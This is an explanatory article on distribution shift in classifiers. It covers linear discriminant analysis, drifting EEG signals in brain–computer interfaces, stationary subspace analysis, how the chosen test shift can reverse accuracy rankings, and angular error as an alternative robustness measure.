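# Why test accuracy under distribution shift depends on the shift chosen for the test, and how to evaluate robustness

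## Classifiers trained on data that change over time

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of its test data. It matters a lot for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns from labeled examples, and its developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of new examples that it labels correctly. High accuracy is good evidence that the classifier will keep working if the new examples come from the same source as the training data, but it may not be if the source has changed. Robustness is the ability to keep working through such changes, and researchers often measure it by scoring a classifier on a test set that differs from the training data.

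### Linear classifiers

If a classifier uses two measurements, or features, each example can be plotted as a dot with those features as its coordinates. Two classes of examples might then form overlapping clouds, one red and one blue. A linear classifier divides them with a straight line. An arrow w, at right angles to the line, sets the line's tilt, and a number b, the threshold, sets its position along the arrow. To classify a new dot x, the classifier projects it onto the arrow by computing the weighted sum wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It labels the dot red if the sum is above b and blue otherwise. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but the rule is the same. Doubling both w and b changes no decision, so only the arrow's direction matters, not its length.

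Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in the 1930s, is the standard recipe for choosing w. It needs the mean μ of each class, which is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix Σ of each class, which describes how widely the cloud spreads and how the features vary together. Fisher wanted the direction along which the two means lie far apart relative to the spread within the classes, so LDA maximises

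(wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂))² / (wᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₂)w).

The solution, up to scale, is

w = (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

and the usual threshold lies halfway between the projected means, b = wᵀ(μ₁ + μ₂)/2. An input goes to class 1 when wᵀx > b.

The matrix inverse gives noisy features less weight. Suppose that the class means differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated features, and that within both classes the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. Then Σ₁ + Σ₂ has 2 and 8 on its diagonal, w is (1/2, 1/8), and the first feature gets four times the weight of the second. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, no other classifier makes fewer errors, as Heintz, Francart and Bertrand (2023) note in *Minimally Informed Linear Discriminant Analysis*. The halfway threshold also requires the classes to be equally frequent. These results hold for the distribution whose means and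 covariances were used in the formula.

### Signals that drift

A brain–computer interface turns brain signals into commands for a machine. Many use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. *Towards adaptive classification for BCI* (Shenoy, Krauledat and colleagues, 2006) describes a typical arrangement. In a calibration session, a person imagines moving the left hand, the right hand or the right foot on cue, for 3.5 seconds at a time and 140 times for each movement, while 128 channels record. Software reduces the recording to two to six features, each a measure of signal strength in some combination of electrodes, and LDA fits a classifier to the two movements that are easiest to tell apart. In the feedback sessions, the person imagines the same two movements to steer a cursor towards a target, and the classifier's output moves the cursor. LDA is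 still used in this field. *Adaptive LDA Classifier Enhances Real-Time Control of an EEG Brain–Computer Interface* describes a version for imagined syllables that updates itself as new signals arrive.

EEG signals are highly non-stationary, meaning that the probability distribution that produces them changes over time. In *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Cecotti, Shah and colleagues (2025) distinguish changes within a session, changes between sessions and differences between people. The causes they list include tiredness, wandering attention, drying electrode gel and small differences in electrode position from one day to the next. Users' brain activity also changes as they learn.

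Accuracy can fall considerably as the data change. In *Decoding real-world visual scenes from alpha and gamma band flicker evoked oscillations*, a decoder used EEG to identify which of two scenes a person was viewing. Its median accuracy was 93.4% within a session and 81.7% across several days, where chance was 50%. Some interfaces are much more stable. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of devices with electrodes inside the skull, includes one participant who controlled a computer for three months without recalibrating the decoder. Researchers are still working to make interfaces reliable across days. For this purpose, Yang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-day and high-quality EEG dataset for motor imagery brain-computer interface*, recorded 51 people on three separate days, with 100 imagined grasps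 of each hand per session.

Analysts cannot estimate a mean or a covariance from a single instant, so they divide a recording into epochs, stretches within which they treat the distribution as constant. (In deep learning, "epoch" instead means one pass through the training data.) Each epoch has its own class means and covariances, and comparing epochs shows what has changed. Blythe (2011), in *Two Projection Pursuit Algorithms for Machine Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a master's thesis from the Technical University of Berlin, applies this view to classification. Within a short window, the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, as LDA assumes, but over a longer period their distributions may change.

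### Four kinds of change

Here x denotes the features and y the label. Then p(y ∣ x) is the probability of a label given the features, and p(x ∣ y) is the distribution of the features within a class.

| Change | What differs between training and test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| In the inputs alone (covariate shift) | p(x) | p(y ∣ x) |
| In class frequencies (label shift) | p(y) | p(x ∣ y) |
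| In the label rule (concept shift) | p(y ∣ x) | p(x) |
| Common displacement of both classes | both class means, by the same amount | the gap between the means, and the covariances |

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives everyday examples of the first three shifts. Training on data from one social media platform and testing on data from another is covariate shift, provided the same post would get the same label on both. If a disease becomes more common but its symptoms in an infected person stay the same, that is label shift. A story that is local news for one newspaper is world news for a newspaper elsewhere, so changing the newspaper changes the label rule even if the stories stay the same. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because, as *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) points out, the task is impossible without some assumption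 about how the two distributions are related.

Covariate shift doesn't change the best decision for any input, but accuracy can still fall if more inputs land where the classes overlap. In the Gaussian setting of LDA, label shift changes the best threshold but not the best direction. Concept shift can make a previously correct decision wrong.

Common displacement is the main change that Shenoy and colleagues found in their EEG data. For fifteen sessions from five people, they calculated how far the calibration classifier would have to move to become optimal for the feedback data. The classifier's line had to slide by more than half the distance between the line and a class mean in every session for two people, and by about a tenth of that distance or less for two others. Sliding the line reduced the estimated error by up to a third. Turning it as well brought a further reduction of 3% or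 less in ten of the fifteen sessions, but of more than a quarter in three, so displacement doesn't account for all of the change.

Shenoy and colleagues also offer an explanation. During calibration there is little to look at, and the visual cortex produces a strong idling rhythm, the alpha rhythm, towards the back of the head. Watching a moving cursor weakens this rhythm whichever movement the person imagines. The data points for both movements therefore shift in the same direction, while the difference between imagined hand and foot movements stays much the same.

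Cecotti and colleagues put the drop in performance between sessions down largely to covariate shift. For a common displacement that description is right only in a special case. Take two equally frequent Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ. The logarithm of the odds that an input x belongs to class 1 is

βᵀx − βᵀ(μ₁ + μ₂)/2, where β = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

and β is the LDA direction, up to scale. If both means move by a vector δ, the log-odds at every x fall by βᵀδ. Hence p(y ∣ x) stays the same only when βᵀδ = 0, that is, when the displacement runs at right angles to the LDA direction. Any other displacement changes the odds at a given input, and a classifier that keeps its old threshold then makes more errors than before.

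### What a held-out test set guarantees

The usual protection against overrating a classifier is a held-out test set, a batch of examples that plays no part in training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which the error on such a set is a valid measure of the expected error, meaning the average error over the whole distribution. The test examples must be independent of the classifier, they must be independent samples from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows how many are enough. With m test examples, the probability that the measured error misses the expected error by more than t is at most

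2 exp(−2mt²).

For 1,000 examples and a margin of five percentage points, this comes to about 1.3%.

*No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that the bound holds for any classifier, learning algorithm and training set, as long as the test examples are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. Non-stationarity can violate this condition. Testers ordinarily split one body of data at random, so the training and test examples share a distribution, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) includes this assumption in its version of the theorem. The result then applies to later use only if later data share that distribution too. Accuracy on held-out calibration trials is a sound guide to accuracy on further calibration trials, but it does not guarantee that the classifier will steer a cursor accurately next week. Blythe makes the general point that if the process behind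 the data is non-stationary, generalisation from training set to test set is not guaranteed.

A tester can instead collect the test set from a feedback session, but the inequality then applies only to that session's distribution. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different one. For a given training distribution, a classifier has one in-distribution accuracy and a separate out-of-distribution accuracy for every other distribution.

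EEG data also don't fully meet the independence condition, even within a session. Shenoy and colleagues classify one-second windows that start 40 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring windows contain nearly the same signal. They keep all the windows from a trial on the same side of the split, probably for this or a similar reason.

### Stable and unstable features

Some parts of the data may change less than others. A feature is stable if its relation to the label stays the same across distributions, and unstable if that relation changes. In the EEG example, a feature that captured only the difference between hand and foot imagery would be close to stable, and one that also picked up the alpha rhythm would be unstable.

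An unstable feature can still be very informative in the training data, so LDA will use it. Blythe illustrates this with a drawing of two classes over two epochs. The vertical direction separates the classes, and the data do not move along it between epochs. A diagonal direction separates them better on the training data, but it runs partly along the direction in which the data move. LDA picks the diagonal because the ratio it maximises contains no term for change between epochs.

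In practice the stable part of a signal rarely arrives on a channel of its own, since each electrode picks up a blend of many sources in the brain. Stationary subspace analysis (SSA), a method that dates from 2009, models the blend as a fixed linear mixture:

x(t) = A s(t) = Aˢ sˢ(t) + Aⁿ sⁿ(t).

Here x(t) is the vector of measurements at time t, sˢ(t) contains the stationary sources, and sⁿ(t) contains the non-stationary ones. The mixing matrix A, made up of the column blocks Aˢ and Aⁿ, is unknown, invertible and constant over time. For example, suppose one electrode records s + n and another records s − n, where s is stationary and n drifts. Both recordings drift, so discarding one still leaves a recording that drifts, but adding them gives 2s, which does not drift.

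SSA looks for such combinations without knowing A. It computes the mean and covariance of the measurements in each epoch, treats each epoch as a Gaussian, and searches for the projection under which the epochs differ least from their average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. SSA can in principle recover the stationary sources, up to a linear transformation among themselves, but not the non-stationary ones, because a drifting signal still drifts after one adds any amount of a steady signal to it. *Stationary subspace analysis based on second-order statistics* (2021) points out that the original method checks only means and covariances, not changes in how a signal correlates with its own past. *Stationary subspace analysis for spatial data* (Saarela, Pere and colleagues, 2026) extends the model from time series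 to measurements at different places.

SSA ignores labels, which is a more basic limitation for classification. A stationary direction may contain no information about the class. SSA can also miss a change in the label rule. If two equally frequent classes with the same covariance swap positions between epochs, the rule reverses, but the pooled data look the same, so SSA detects no change. Blythe therefore proposed stationary LDA (sLDA), a variant of LDA that also penalises directions along which the training data change between epochs.

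The obvious way to compare sLDA with LDA is to train both on the early epochs and score them on a later one. In a simulation, the tester must also choose how the later epoch differs from the earlier ones. Blythe asks in a thesis what anyone can learn about the classifier from its test score if the tester chooses the shift.

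## How the chosen test shift sets a classifier's accuracy

Blythe argues that a single test score reveals little about a classifier, because a tester can choose any test data for given training data, and that choice determines how well each method does. Suppose LDA relies partly on a direction along which the training data drift slightly. A tester who makes the test data drift a long way in that direction will ruin LDA's accuracy and barely affect a classifier that avoids the direction. Blythe concludes that any comparison based on accuracy under one fixed pattern of change "is data dependent and lacks objectivity", and therefore compares the methods first by the angle between the direction each one learns and a known correct direction.

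Blythe describes only the case in which LDA loses to sLDA, but a different choice of test shift can produce the opposite result. If the test data hardly drift, LDA benefits from using a direction that still separates the classes well, and a classifier that relies less on that direction is less accurate.

### Three classifiers and one offset

A small example shows both outcomes. Each input has one unstable and one stable feature. Within each class, the features are independent and have variance 1. The two classes are equally common. In the training data, the class means differ by τ = 2 on the unstable feature and by b = 1.2 on the stable one. (Here b is the gap between means, not the threshold b of the previous section.) Blythe uses the same values in a larger simulation. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, the means are (1, 0.6) for class 1 and (−1, −0.6) for class 2.

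A linear classifier with direction (wₙ, wₛ), scaled to length 1, computes wₙxₙ + wₛxₛ and chooses class 1 if the result is positive. Within each class the result has variance 1, because wₙ² + wₛ² = 1. The two class averages are m/2 and −m/2, where

m = wₙτ + wₛb.

At test time, both class means move by the same amount a, the offset, along the unstable feature. The class averages become m/2 + wₙa and −m/2 + wₙa, but the threshold stays at zero. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The classifier is right about class 1 with probability Φ(m/2 + wₙa) and about class 2 with probability Φ(m/2 − wₙa), so its accuracy is

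½[Φ(m/2 − wₙa) + Φ(m/2 + wₙa)].

A positive offset raises accuracy on class 1 and lowers it on class 2. The loss is larger than the gain because the classifier was already right about most of class 1. A negative offset of the same size gives the same overall accuracy, but the gain is on class 2 and the loss is on class 1.

Classifier A weights the unstable and stable features in the ratio 2 to 1.2, which is the LDA solution for these data. Classifier B halves the weight on the unstable feature, so its ratio is 1 to 1.2. Classifier C uses only the stable feature.

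| Offset a | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 72.6% | A, B, C |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 72.6% | B, A, C |
| 2 | 64.5% | 71.0% | 72.6% | C, B, A |
| 3 | 54.0% | 60.3% | 72.6% | C, B, A |

For A, wₙ is about 0.857 and m is about 2.332. At an offset of 1, A labels 97.8% of class 1 correctly but only 62.1% of class 2, so its average accuracy across the two classes is 80.0%.

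A (LDA) is the most accurate of the three classifiers up to an offset of about 0.62, B from there to about 1.87, and C beyond that. If only A and C are compared, A is ahead at an offset of 1.4, by 73.9% to 72.6%, but they cross near 1.48, and C is ahead at 1.6, by 72.6% to 70.6%. These are exact expected accuracies, so a larger test set would not settle which classifier is more robust.

The result also depends on keeping the old threshold. If an operator moves the threshold to the midpoint of the displaced classes, the offset cancels out and accuracy is Φ(m/2) at every offset, as in the top row of the table, where A wins. If the classes are equally frequent, the operator can estimate the new midpoint by averaging unlabeled inputs. This is realistic for EEG data like those of Shenoy and colleagues, where displacement is the main change. Which classifier wins on the same data can therefore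 depend on whether the thresholds are updated.

### Accuracy below one half

Blythe writes that a tester can make LDA's performance arbitrarily low. A common offset cannot do this. Since Φ(z) = 1 − Φ(−z), the accuracy formula is the same as

½ + ½[Φ(m/2 − wₙa) − Φ(−m/2 − wₙa)],

and the bracket is positive whenever m is positive. A huge offset pushes almost every example to one side of the threshold. The classifier then gives them all the same label, which is correct for half of them.

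To push accuracy below one half in this example, the tester has to change the gap between the class means. Let τ′ be the gap on the unstable feature at test time, with the midpoint unchanged. Accuracy is then Φ((wₙτ′ + wₛb)/2). If the classes swap places on the unstable feature, τ′ is −2, and accuracy falls to 29.2% for A and 42.9% for B. If they also move further apart, so that τ′ is −6, accuracy falls to 1.2% for A and 7.2% for B. C stays at 72.6% throughout. A tester can also make A look better by widening the gap to 4 in the original order, which raises its accuracy to about 98%.

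Swapping the classes makes a high value of the unstable feature evidence for class 2 instead of class 1. Image classifiers can fail in the same way. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained standard networks to classify colored handwritten digits. Average accuracy was 37.9% when the mix of colors changed between training and test, and 0.3% when the relation between color and label changed. In-distribution accuracy averaged more than 93% in both cases.

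Hu and colleagues also trained six networks to classify faces by gender, with hair color as the feature that shifted. The networks' average accuracy was 87.8% when the hair colors changed, 28.3% when the relation between hair color and gender changed, and 67.7% when both changed. A different network was most accurate under each shift, though in the last case by only 0.02 percentage points. Each shift had its own training set as well as its own test set, so the test shift alone may not explain the differences.

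C's constant score follows from a general theorem. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) study shifts that change how an attribute relates to the label but leave the class frequencies and the distribution of inputs given both label and attribute unchanged. They prove that if a model's output is independent of the attribute given the label, its expected loss is the same under every such shift. Here the attribute is the unstable feature, and the theorem covers both offsets and swaps. They also prove that a model can be the best possible on the training distribution, and nearly perfect there, yet fail under another shift of this kind.

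The guarantee for C holds only if the stable feature stays stable. If the classes swapped places on that feature instead, C's accuracy would be 27.4% and A's would be 70.8%. Training data from several epochs can suggest which features are stable, but can't guarantee that they will stay stable.

### Where two classifiers disagree

The general argument does not need Gaussian classes or linear classifiers. Let f and g be any two classifiers for a two-class problem, and let D be the set of inputs to which they give different labels. Outside D, they are right or wrong together. Inside D, exactly one of them is right about each example. So, for any test distribution,

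accuracy of f − accuracy of g = P(input in D, f right) − P(input in D, g right).

Let D be the set of inputs on which classifiers f and g disagree. If the tester draws every input from D and labels it with f's prediction, f scores 100% and g scores 0%. Using g's predictions as the labels reverses the scores. This works for any two classifiers that disagree on at least one input, provided the tester can choose the labels as well as the inputs.

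Often each input has a fixed correct label, so the tester can choose only the inputs. If f is right on some possible inputs in D and g is right on others, the tester can reverse the ranking by moving probability from one group to the other. If f is right everywhere in D, no choice of inputs can give g higher accuracy.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example of how the chosen test shift sets a classifier's accuracy. In a version with numbers, the inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 0 from 0.85 to 0.95 and 1 everywhere else. Classifier f predicts 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it, while g always predicts 1. On training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, f is 95% accurate and g is 90% accurate. No other single-threshold rule like f does better on that distribution, so f would be preferred even with unlimited training data. But if the test inputs all lie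 between 0.95 and 1, f scores 0% and g scores 100%. The two classifiers disagree only above 0.85, where f is right for the first two-thirds of the range and g for the last third.

When classes overlap, an input determines only the odds of each label. A pure covariate shift can then reverse the ranking of two classifiers only if each picks the more likely label somewhere in D. In the example with A, B and C, the log-odds of class 1 in the training distribution are 2xₙ + 1.2xₛ, and A chooses class 1 exactly when this sum is positive. A therefore picks the more likely label everywhere, so no pure covariate shift can make it lose to another classifier. A loses in the table because an offset also changes the odds of each label at a given input. By the formula in the previous section, an offset of a lowers the log-odds of class 1 by 2a at every input.

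B cannot be less accurate than C under covariate shift either, because B predicts the more likely label wherever the two disagree. But a classifier that uses only the unstable feature can be more or less accurate than C, depending on the test inputs. At the point (1, −1), this classifier predicts class 1 and C predicts class 2, and the training odds give class 1 a probability of 69%. At (0.5, −2), each predicts the same class as before, but class 2 has a probability of 80%. The unstable-feature classifier is therefore more accurate on test inputs gathered near the first point, and C is more accurate on inputs gathered near the second, even though the label rule is the same in both places.

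### Shifts that cannot change a ranking

Some shifts leave the order of two classifiers alone, even if they change both scores. The conditions follow from the formulas above.

| Shift | When the ranking must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Change outside the disagreement region | The distribution of inputs and labels within the region stays the same |
| Covariate shift | One classifier picks the likelier label throughout the region |
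| Label shift | One classifier is more accurate on both classes |
| Common displacement of both classes | The displacement is at right angles to both classifiers' directions |
| Change in an attribute's relation to the label | Both classifiers meet the condition of Yi and colleagues |

In the first row, the shift may make disagreements more or less common. That widens or narrows the gap between the scores, but the same classifier still scores higher.

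The label-shift condition holds because accuracy is an average over the two classes, weighted by their frequency. With no offset, A is 87.8% accurate on each class and C is 72.6%, so class frequencies don't affect either score. With an offset of 1, A is more accurate than C on class 1 but less accurate on class 2, so C has higher overall accuracy if class 2 makes up more than about 71% of the test examples.

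All five conditions concern the classifiers as well as the shift, so knowing that a test set involves "covariate shift", for instance, is not enough to tell whether it could reverse a ranking. A tester can find the inputs on which two classifiers disagree by running both on the same unlabeled data. Finding out which classifier is right on those inputs requires labels, or an assumption about how the labels behave.

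### Impossibility results

Theorists have proved related limits on what any learner can achieve if the test distribution is unrestricted. The reason is much the same. Two possible worlds can produce the same training data but differ on the test data.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with curves instead of classes. A certain polynomial stays within 1.1% of the sine function between −π and π but quickly diverges from it outside that range. The researchers fitted two models to points from the sine curve using SINDy, a method that looks for a short formula. One model received sin x and cos x as inputs, and the other received x. Both had 0.0% error within the training range. Between π and 3π, the first model had 0.0% error when scored against the sine, and the second had an error above 9,999%. Scored against the polynomial,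 the same predictions had errors of 99.8% and 42.5%, respectively. The ranking of the two models therefore depended on which curve the researchers used to score them, even though both fit the training data equally well.

Validation within the training range may not help. Aguilar and colleagues consider n noisy observations from one of two curves whose typical gap in that range is ε, where the noise has standard deviation σ. Any procedure for deciding which curve produced the data must, for at least one of the two curves, be right with probability no higher than

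Φ(√n ε / 2σ).

If the gap is 1% of the noise level, this is 52% for 100 observations and 69% for 10,000. The limit applies to cross-validation and held-out error as well as to training error. More data help, and the sine experiment had no noise, so its data could in principle have identified the curve. But a gap that is small inside the training range can be arbitrarily large outside it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and at least three candidate rules for labeling them 0 or 1, then for any training-set size M, some choice of M training inputs prevents every learner from recovering all the candidate rules. This is because, with only two labels, at least two of any three rules must agree on each input. Since there are infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules agrees on infinitely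 many of them. If all M training inputs come from those, the training data are identical whichever of the two rules is true, so the learner gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

Yang and colleagues show that the problem remains even when a learner is allowed a small error instead of having to recover the rule exactly. They also show that if the order in which inputs become available is fixed and the list of candidate rules is finite, a learner can identify the true rule after finitely many steps. A guarantee therefore applies only to a particular set of rules and a particular division between training and test. For example, a proof that a model trained on short strings will handle longer ones doesn't show that a model trained on easy theorems will handle harder ones.

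A general claim of robustness needs an assumption about which shifts can occur, because some division provably defeats every learner and a tester can construct a test that reverses a ranking. These results don't show that such divisions are common, or that the reverse ranking is equally likely in practice.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine which assumptions would be enough. Their learner sees labeled training examples and unlabeled test examples. They consider three assumptions:

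- The training and test inputs have similar distributions.
- Some available classifier has low error on both distributions.
- The label rule is the same in both, as in covariate shift.

Without either of the first two assumptions, the remaining ones do not guarantee success. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* states that in this case, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labeling of the inputs makes the test error at least one half with probability at least one half.

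The survey also shows that a classifier can fail on test inputs that closely resemble its training inputs. In its example, the training inputs are odd multiples of a tiny spacing, all with label 0, and the test inputs are even multiples, all with label 1. The label rule is technically the same for both sets because they share no points. A classifier with a single threshold can hardly tell the two sets of inputs apart, but one that fits the training data gets almost every test example wrong.

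Ben David and colleagues apply similar reasoning to reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to training examples resembling the test inputs. They describe pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. A test of reweighting would therefore show benefit or harm depending on which task the tester used.

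There is also a positive result, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents. Let h be the classifier in use and let h* be the available classifier with the lowest total error on the two distributions. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the probability that h and h* disagree on a test input. The probability of disagreement may differ between training and test, but by no more than d, the largest such difference for any pair of available classifiers. On the training distribution, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Putting these steps together gives

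test error of h ≤ training error of h + d + λ,

where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the two distributions, and "training error" means expected error on the training distribution. If d and λ are both small, a classifier that does well in training must also do well on the test. For large shifts the bound is often useless. For classifier A at an offset of 3, d is at least 0.68 and λ is at least 0.24, so the bound is above 100%, while the actual error is 46%.

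Another option is to let the classifier decline to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out that if a classifier gets even one input wrong, an adversary can fill a test set with copies of that input. This is a practical concern for spam filters, for example. Their method trains an ordinary classifier, then looks for alternatives that agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on many of the unlabeled test inputs. It abstains on the inputs where they disagree.

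With enough data, this method makes few errors on the test inputs it answers and rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution. It requires the label rule to stay the same, so it gives no protection if the classes swap places on the unstable feature. The classifier may also abstain on most test inputs if they are very different from the training inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a related approach, where the learner may reject the whole test set if it detects a shift. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or letting the learner sometimes decline to answer.

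### When the deployment distribution is known

When the deployment distribution is known, it determines which shift to test, and accuracy on that distribution is the right measure. Someone who knows that every future session will have an offset of 1, and who can't update the threshold, should choose B, even though C would be more accurate at an offset of 3. If the test set is drawn from the deployment distribution, the usual statistical guarantee for held-out data also applies again.

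The deployment distribution can itself include variation. Blythe notes that if each epoch's offset is drawn at random from a fixed Gaussian distribution, the data pooled over many epochs are also Gaussian, with a larger variance. Given enough epochs, ordinary LDA then needs no special allowance for the changes. In the example, if the offset has mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the unstable feature rises from 1 to 2, which halves its LDA weight from 2 to 1 and gives classifier B. Over many sessions, B averages 82.3%, A 81.2% and C 72.6%, and no classifier can beat B's average without information about the current session's offset. In a single session with an offset of 3, however, B gets only 60.3%.

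So the objection is correct when a developer knows where the classifier will be used and has data from there, or can at least say how often each shift will occur. The resulting score measures accuracy in that deployment, not robustness in general. For classifier A, the displacements that Shenoy and colleagues measured in EEG sessions correspond to offsets of more than 0.68 in every session for two people, and of about 0.14 or less for two others. B would be more accurate than A for the first two people, at least until both became very inaccurate, and A would be more accurate for the other two. A developer who tested on each person's own sessions would therefore be right to choose different classifiers for the two pairs.

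## Angular error against a known direction

Blythe's alternative to a test score is to compare directions. Let w be the direction that a linear classifier learned and v a direction declared to be the true one. The angular error is the angle between them,

θ = arccos(|wᵀv| / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Because of the absolute value, an arrow and its reverse count as the same line, so θ lies between 0° and 90°. A classifier with its two labels the wrong way round therefore gets the same angle as a correct one.

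If the stable feature is the true direction in the two-feature example, then v = (0, 1) and the angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the unstable weight to the stable weight. The angle is 59.0° for A (a ratio of 2 to 1.2), 39.8° for B (1 to 1.2) and 0° for C. The formula doesn't include the offset, so calculating the angles doesn't require a test set, and choosing another shift can't change them or reverse the ranking. A different training sample would still give a slightly different w, so Blythe repeats each simulation 100 times.

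If w has length 1, its weight on the unstable feature is sin θ, so a smaller angle means less exposure to drift. But θ also determines how far apart the classes lie along w. This gap is widest at A's 59.0°, and the angular error doesn't reflect it.

With two or more stable features, every direction in the plane or larger subspace that they span is stable. The natural measure is the angle between w and the nearest direction in that subspace. To compare two subspaces, researchers use principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. For example, two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is the angle between the planes.

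### From angle to error rate

Under some conditions the angle is also an error rate. Suppose that the labels follow v exactly, that both boundaries pass through the origin, that w and v point to the same side, and that the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the geometric argument. In the plane that contains w and v, the two boundaries are lines that cross at the origin at an angle θ. The learned rule and the true rule disagree in two opposite wedges, each θ wide. Together the wedges fill 2θ of a full turn of 2π, so

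error rate = θ/π.

An angular error of 20° then means that the classifier mislabels 20/180, or 11.1%, of inputs.

Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, analyse a model in which the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the label is the sign of vᵀx. Such an input can be written as x = Σ^½z, where z is spread evenly in all directions. Then wᵀx = (Σ^½w)ᵀz, so the wedge argument applies to Σ^½w and Σ^½v in place of w and v. The error rate is

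arccos(wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)) / π.

This is still an angle divided by π, but the angle now depends on the covariance, which can change it substantially. Let v lie along the second of two axes, with w 20° away from it.

| Variance on first axis | Variance on second axis | Plain angle | Covariance-weighted angle | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20° | 20° | 11.1% |
| 25 | 1 | 20° | 61.2° | 34.0% |
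| 1/25 | 1 | 20° | 4.2° | 2.3% |

The classifier wrongly gives some weight to the first feature, which causes many errors if that feature varies widely and hardly any if it is nearly constant. The plain angle is the same in all three rows but matches the error rate only in the first. Reporting it as a measure of error therefore favours the input distribution with equal variance in every direction.

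Angle and error are also linked for many other distributions. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) relates the two for a family of "bounded" distributions. To see why, suppose that, in the plane of w and v, the density of inputs is at least c everywhere within a distance r of the origin. Inside that circle, the two wedges where the classifiers disagree have a total area of θr², so the probability of disagreement is at least cr²θ. A large angle therefore guarantees some error, but the amount depends on c and r, which are properties of the input distribution.

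### Units of measurement

The plain angle also changes with the units of the features. Suppose someone records the unstable feature in units a tenth as large, so that every value is ten times as big. To keep the same predictions, each classifier's weight on that feature must be divided by ten, so A's falls from 2 to 0.2. A's angle then falls from 59.0° to 9.5°, and B's from 39.8° to 4.8°.

With three features, a change of units can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the true direction lies along the third feature. A classifier with weights (0.3, 0, 1) then has an angular error of 16.7°, smaller than the 21.8° error of a classifier with weights (0, 0.4, 1). Doubling the size of the first feature's unit halves that feature's values, so the first classifier's weight on it doubles to 0.6. Its error rises to 31.0°, while the second classifier's error stays at 21.8° and is now the smaller of the two.

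The covariance-weighted angle doesn't have this problem, because a change of units alters Σ and the weights in ways that cancel. But it requires choosing whether to estimate Σ from the training data, one particular test session or a pool of sessions, and each choice can give a different angle. We therefore have to fix either the units or an input distribution, and the angle was meant partly to avoid depending on an input distribution.

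Blythe's simulations have natural units, which few real data sets do. Each source has variance 1 within each class and epoch, and the simulations mix the sources with an orthogonal matrix, which leaves lengths and angles unchanged.

Units can affect learning too. Rescaling a feature doesn't change LDA's predictions, because the weights adjust to compensate, but it does change the predictions of many methods that penalise large weights or stop training early. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) applies this to linear probes, which are linear models fitted to a neural network's internal activations. Whitening transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening before fitting substantially reduced the probes' reliance on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but don't determine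 it, without needing to know which features were spurious.

### Thresholds and noisy labels

The angular error does not depend on the threshold. If C's threshold moves from 0 to 3, its direction is still perfect, but it assigns almost every input to class 2 and its accuracy on the training distribution is 50.4%. Two classifiers with the same direction, and therefore the same angular error, can have very different accuracies on drifting data if only one of them updates its threshold.

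The effect of a given angular error θ also depends on where the boundary lies. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) considers a learned rule and a true rule with the same threshold, t standard deviations from the centre of the inputs. For t of at least 1 and small enough θ, the two rules disagree with probability at most a constant times θφ(t), where φ is the standard normal density. For small angles, the disagreement is close to (θ/π)exp(−t²/2). With an error of 5°, the rules disagree on 2.8% of inputs at t = 0 and about 0.4% at t = 2. At t = 2, however, the rarer class makes up only 2.3% of inputs, so the disagreement is about a sixth the size of that class.

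Noise in the labels weakens the connection further. In *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023), the label is the sign of vᵀx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², where v has length 1 and each feature has variance 1. The error rate is

arccos(cos θ / √(1 + σ²)) / π.

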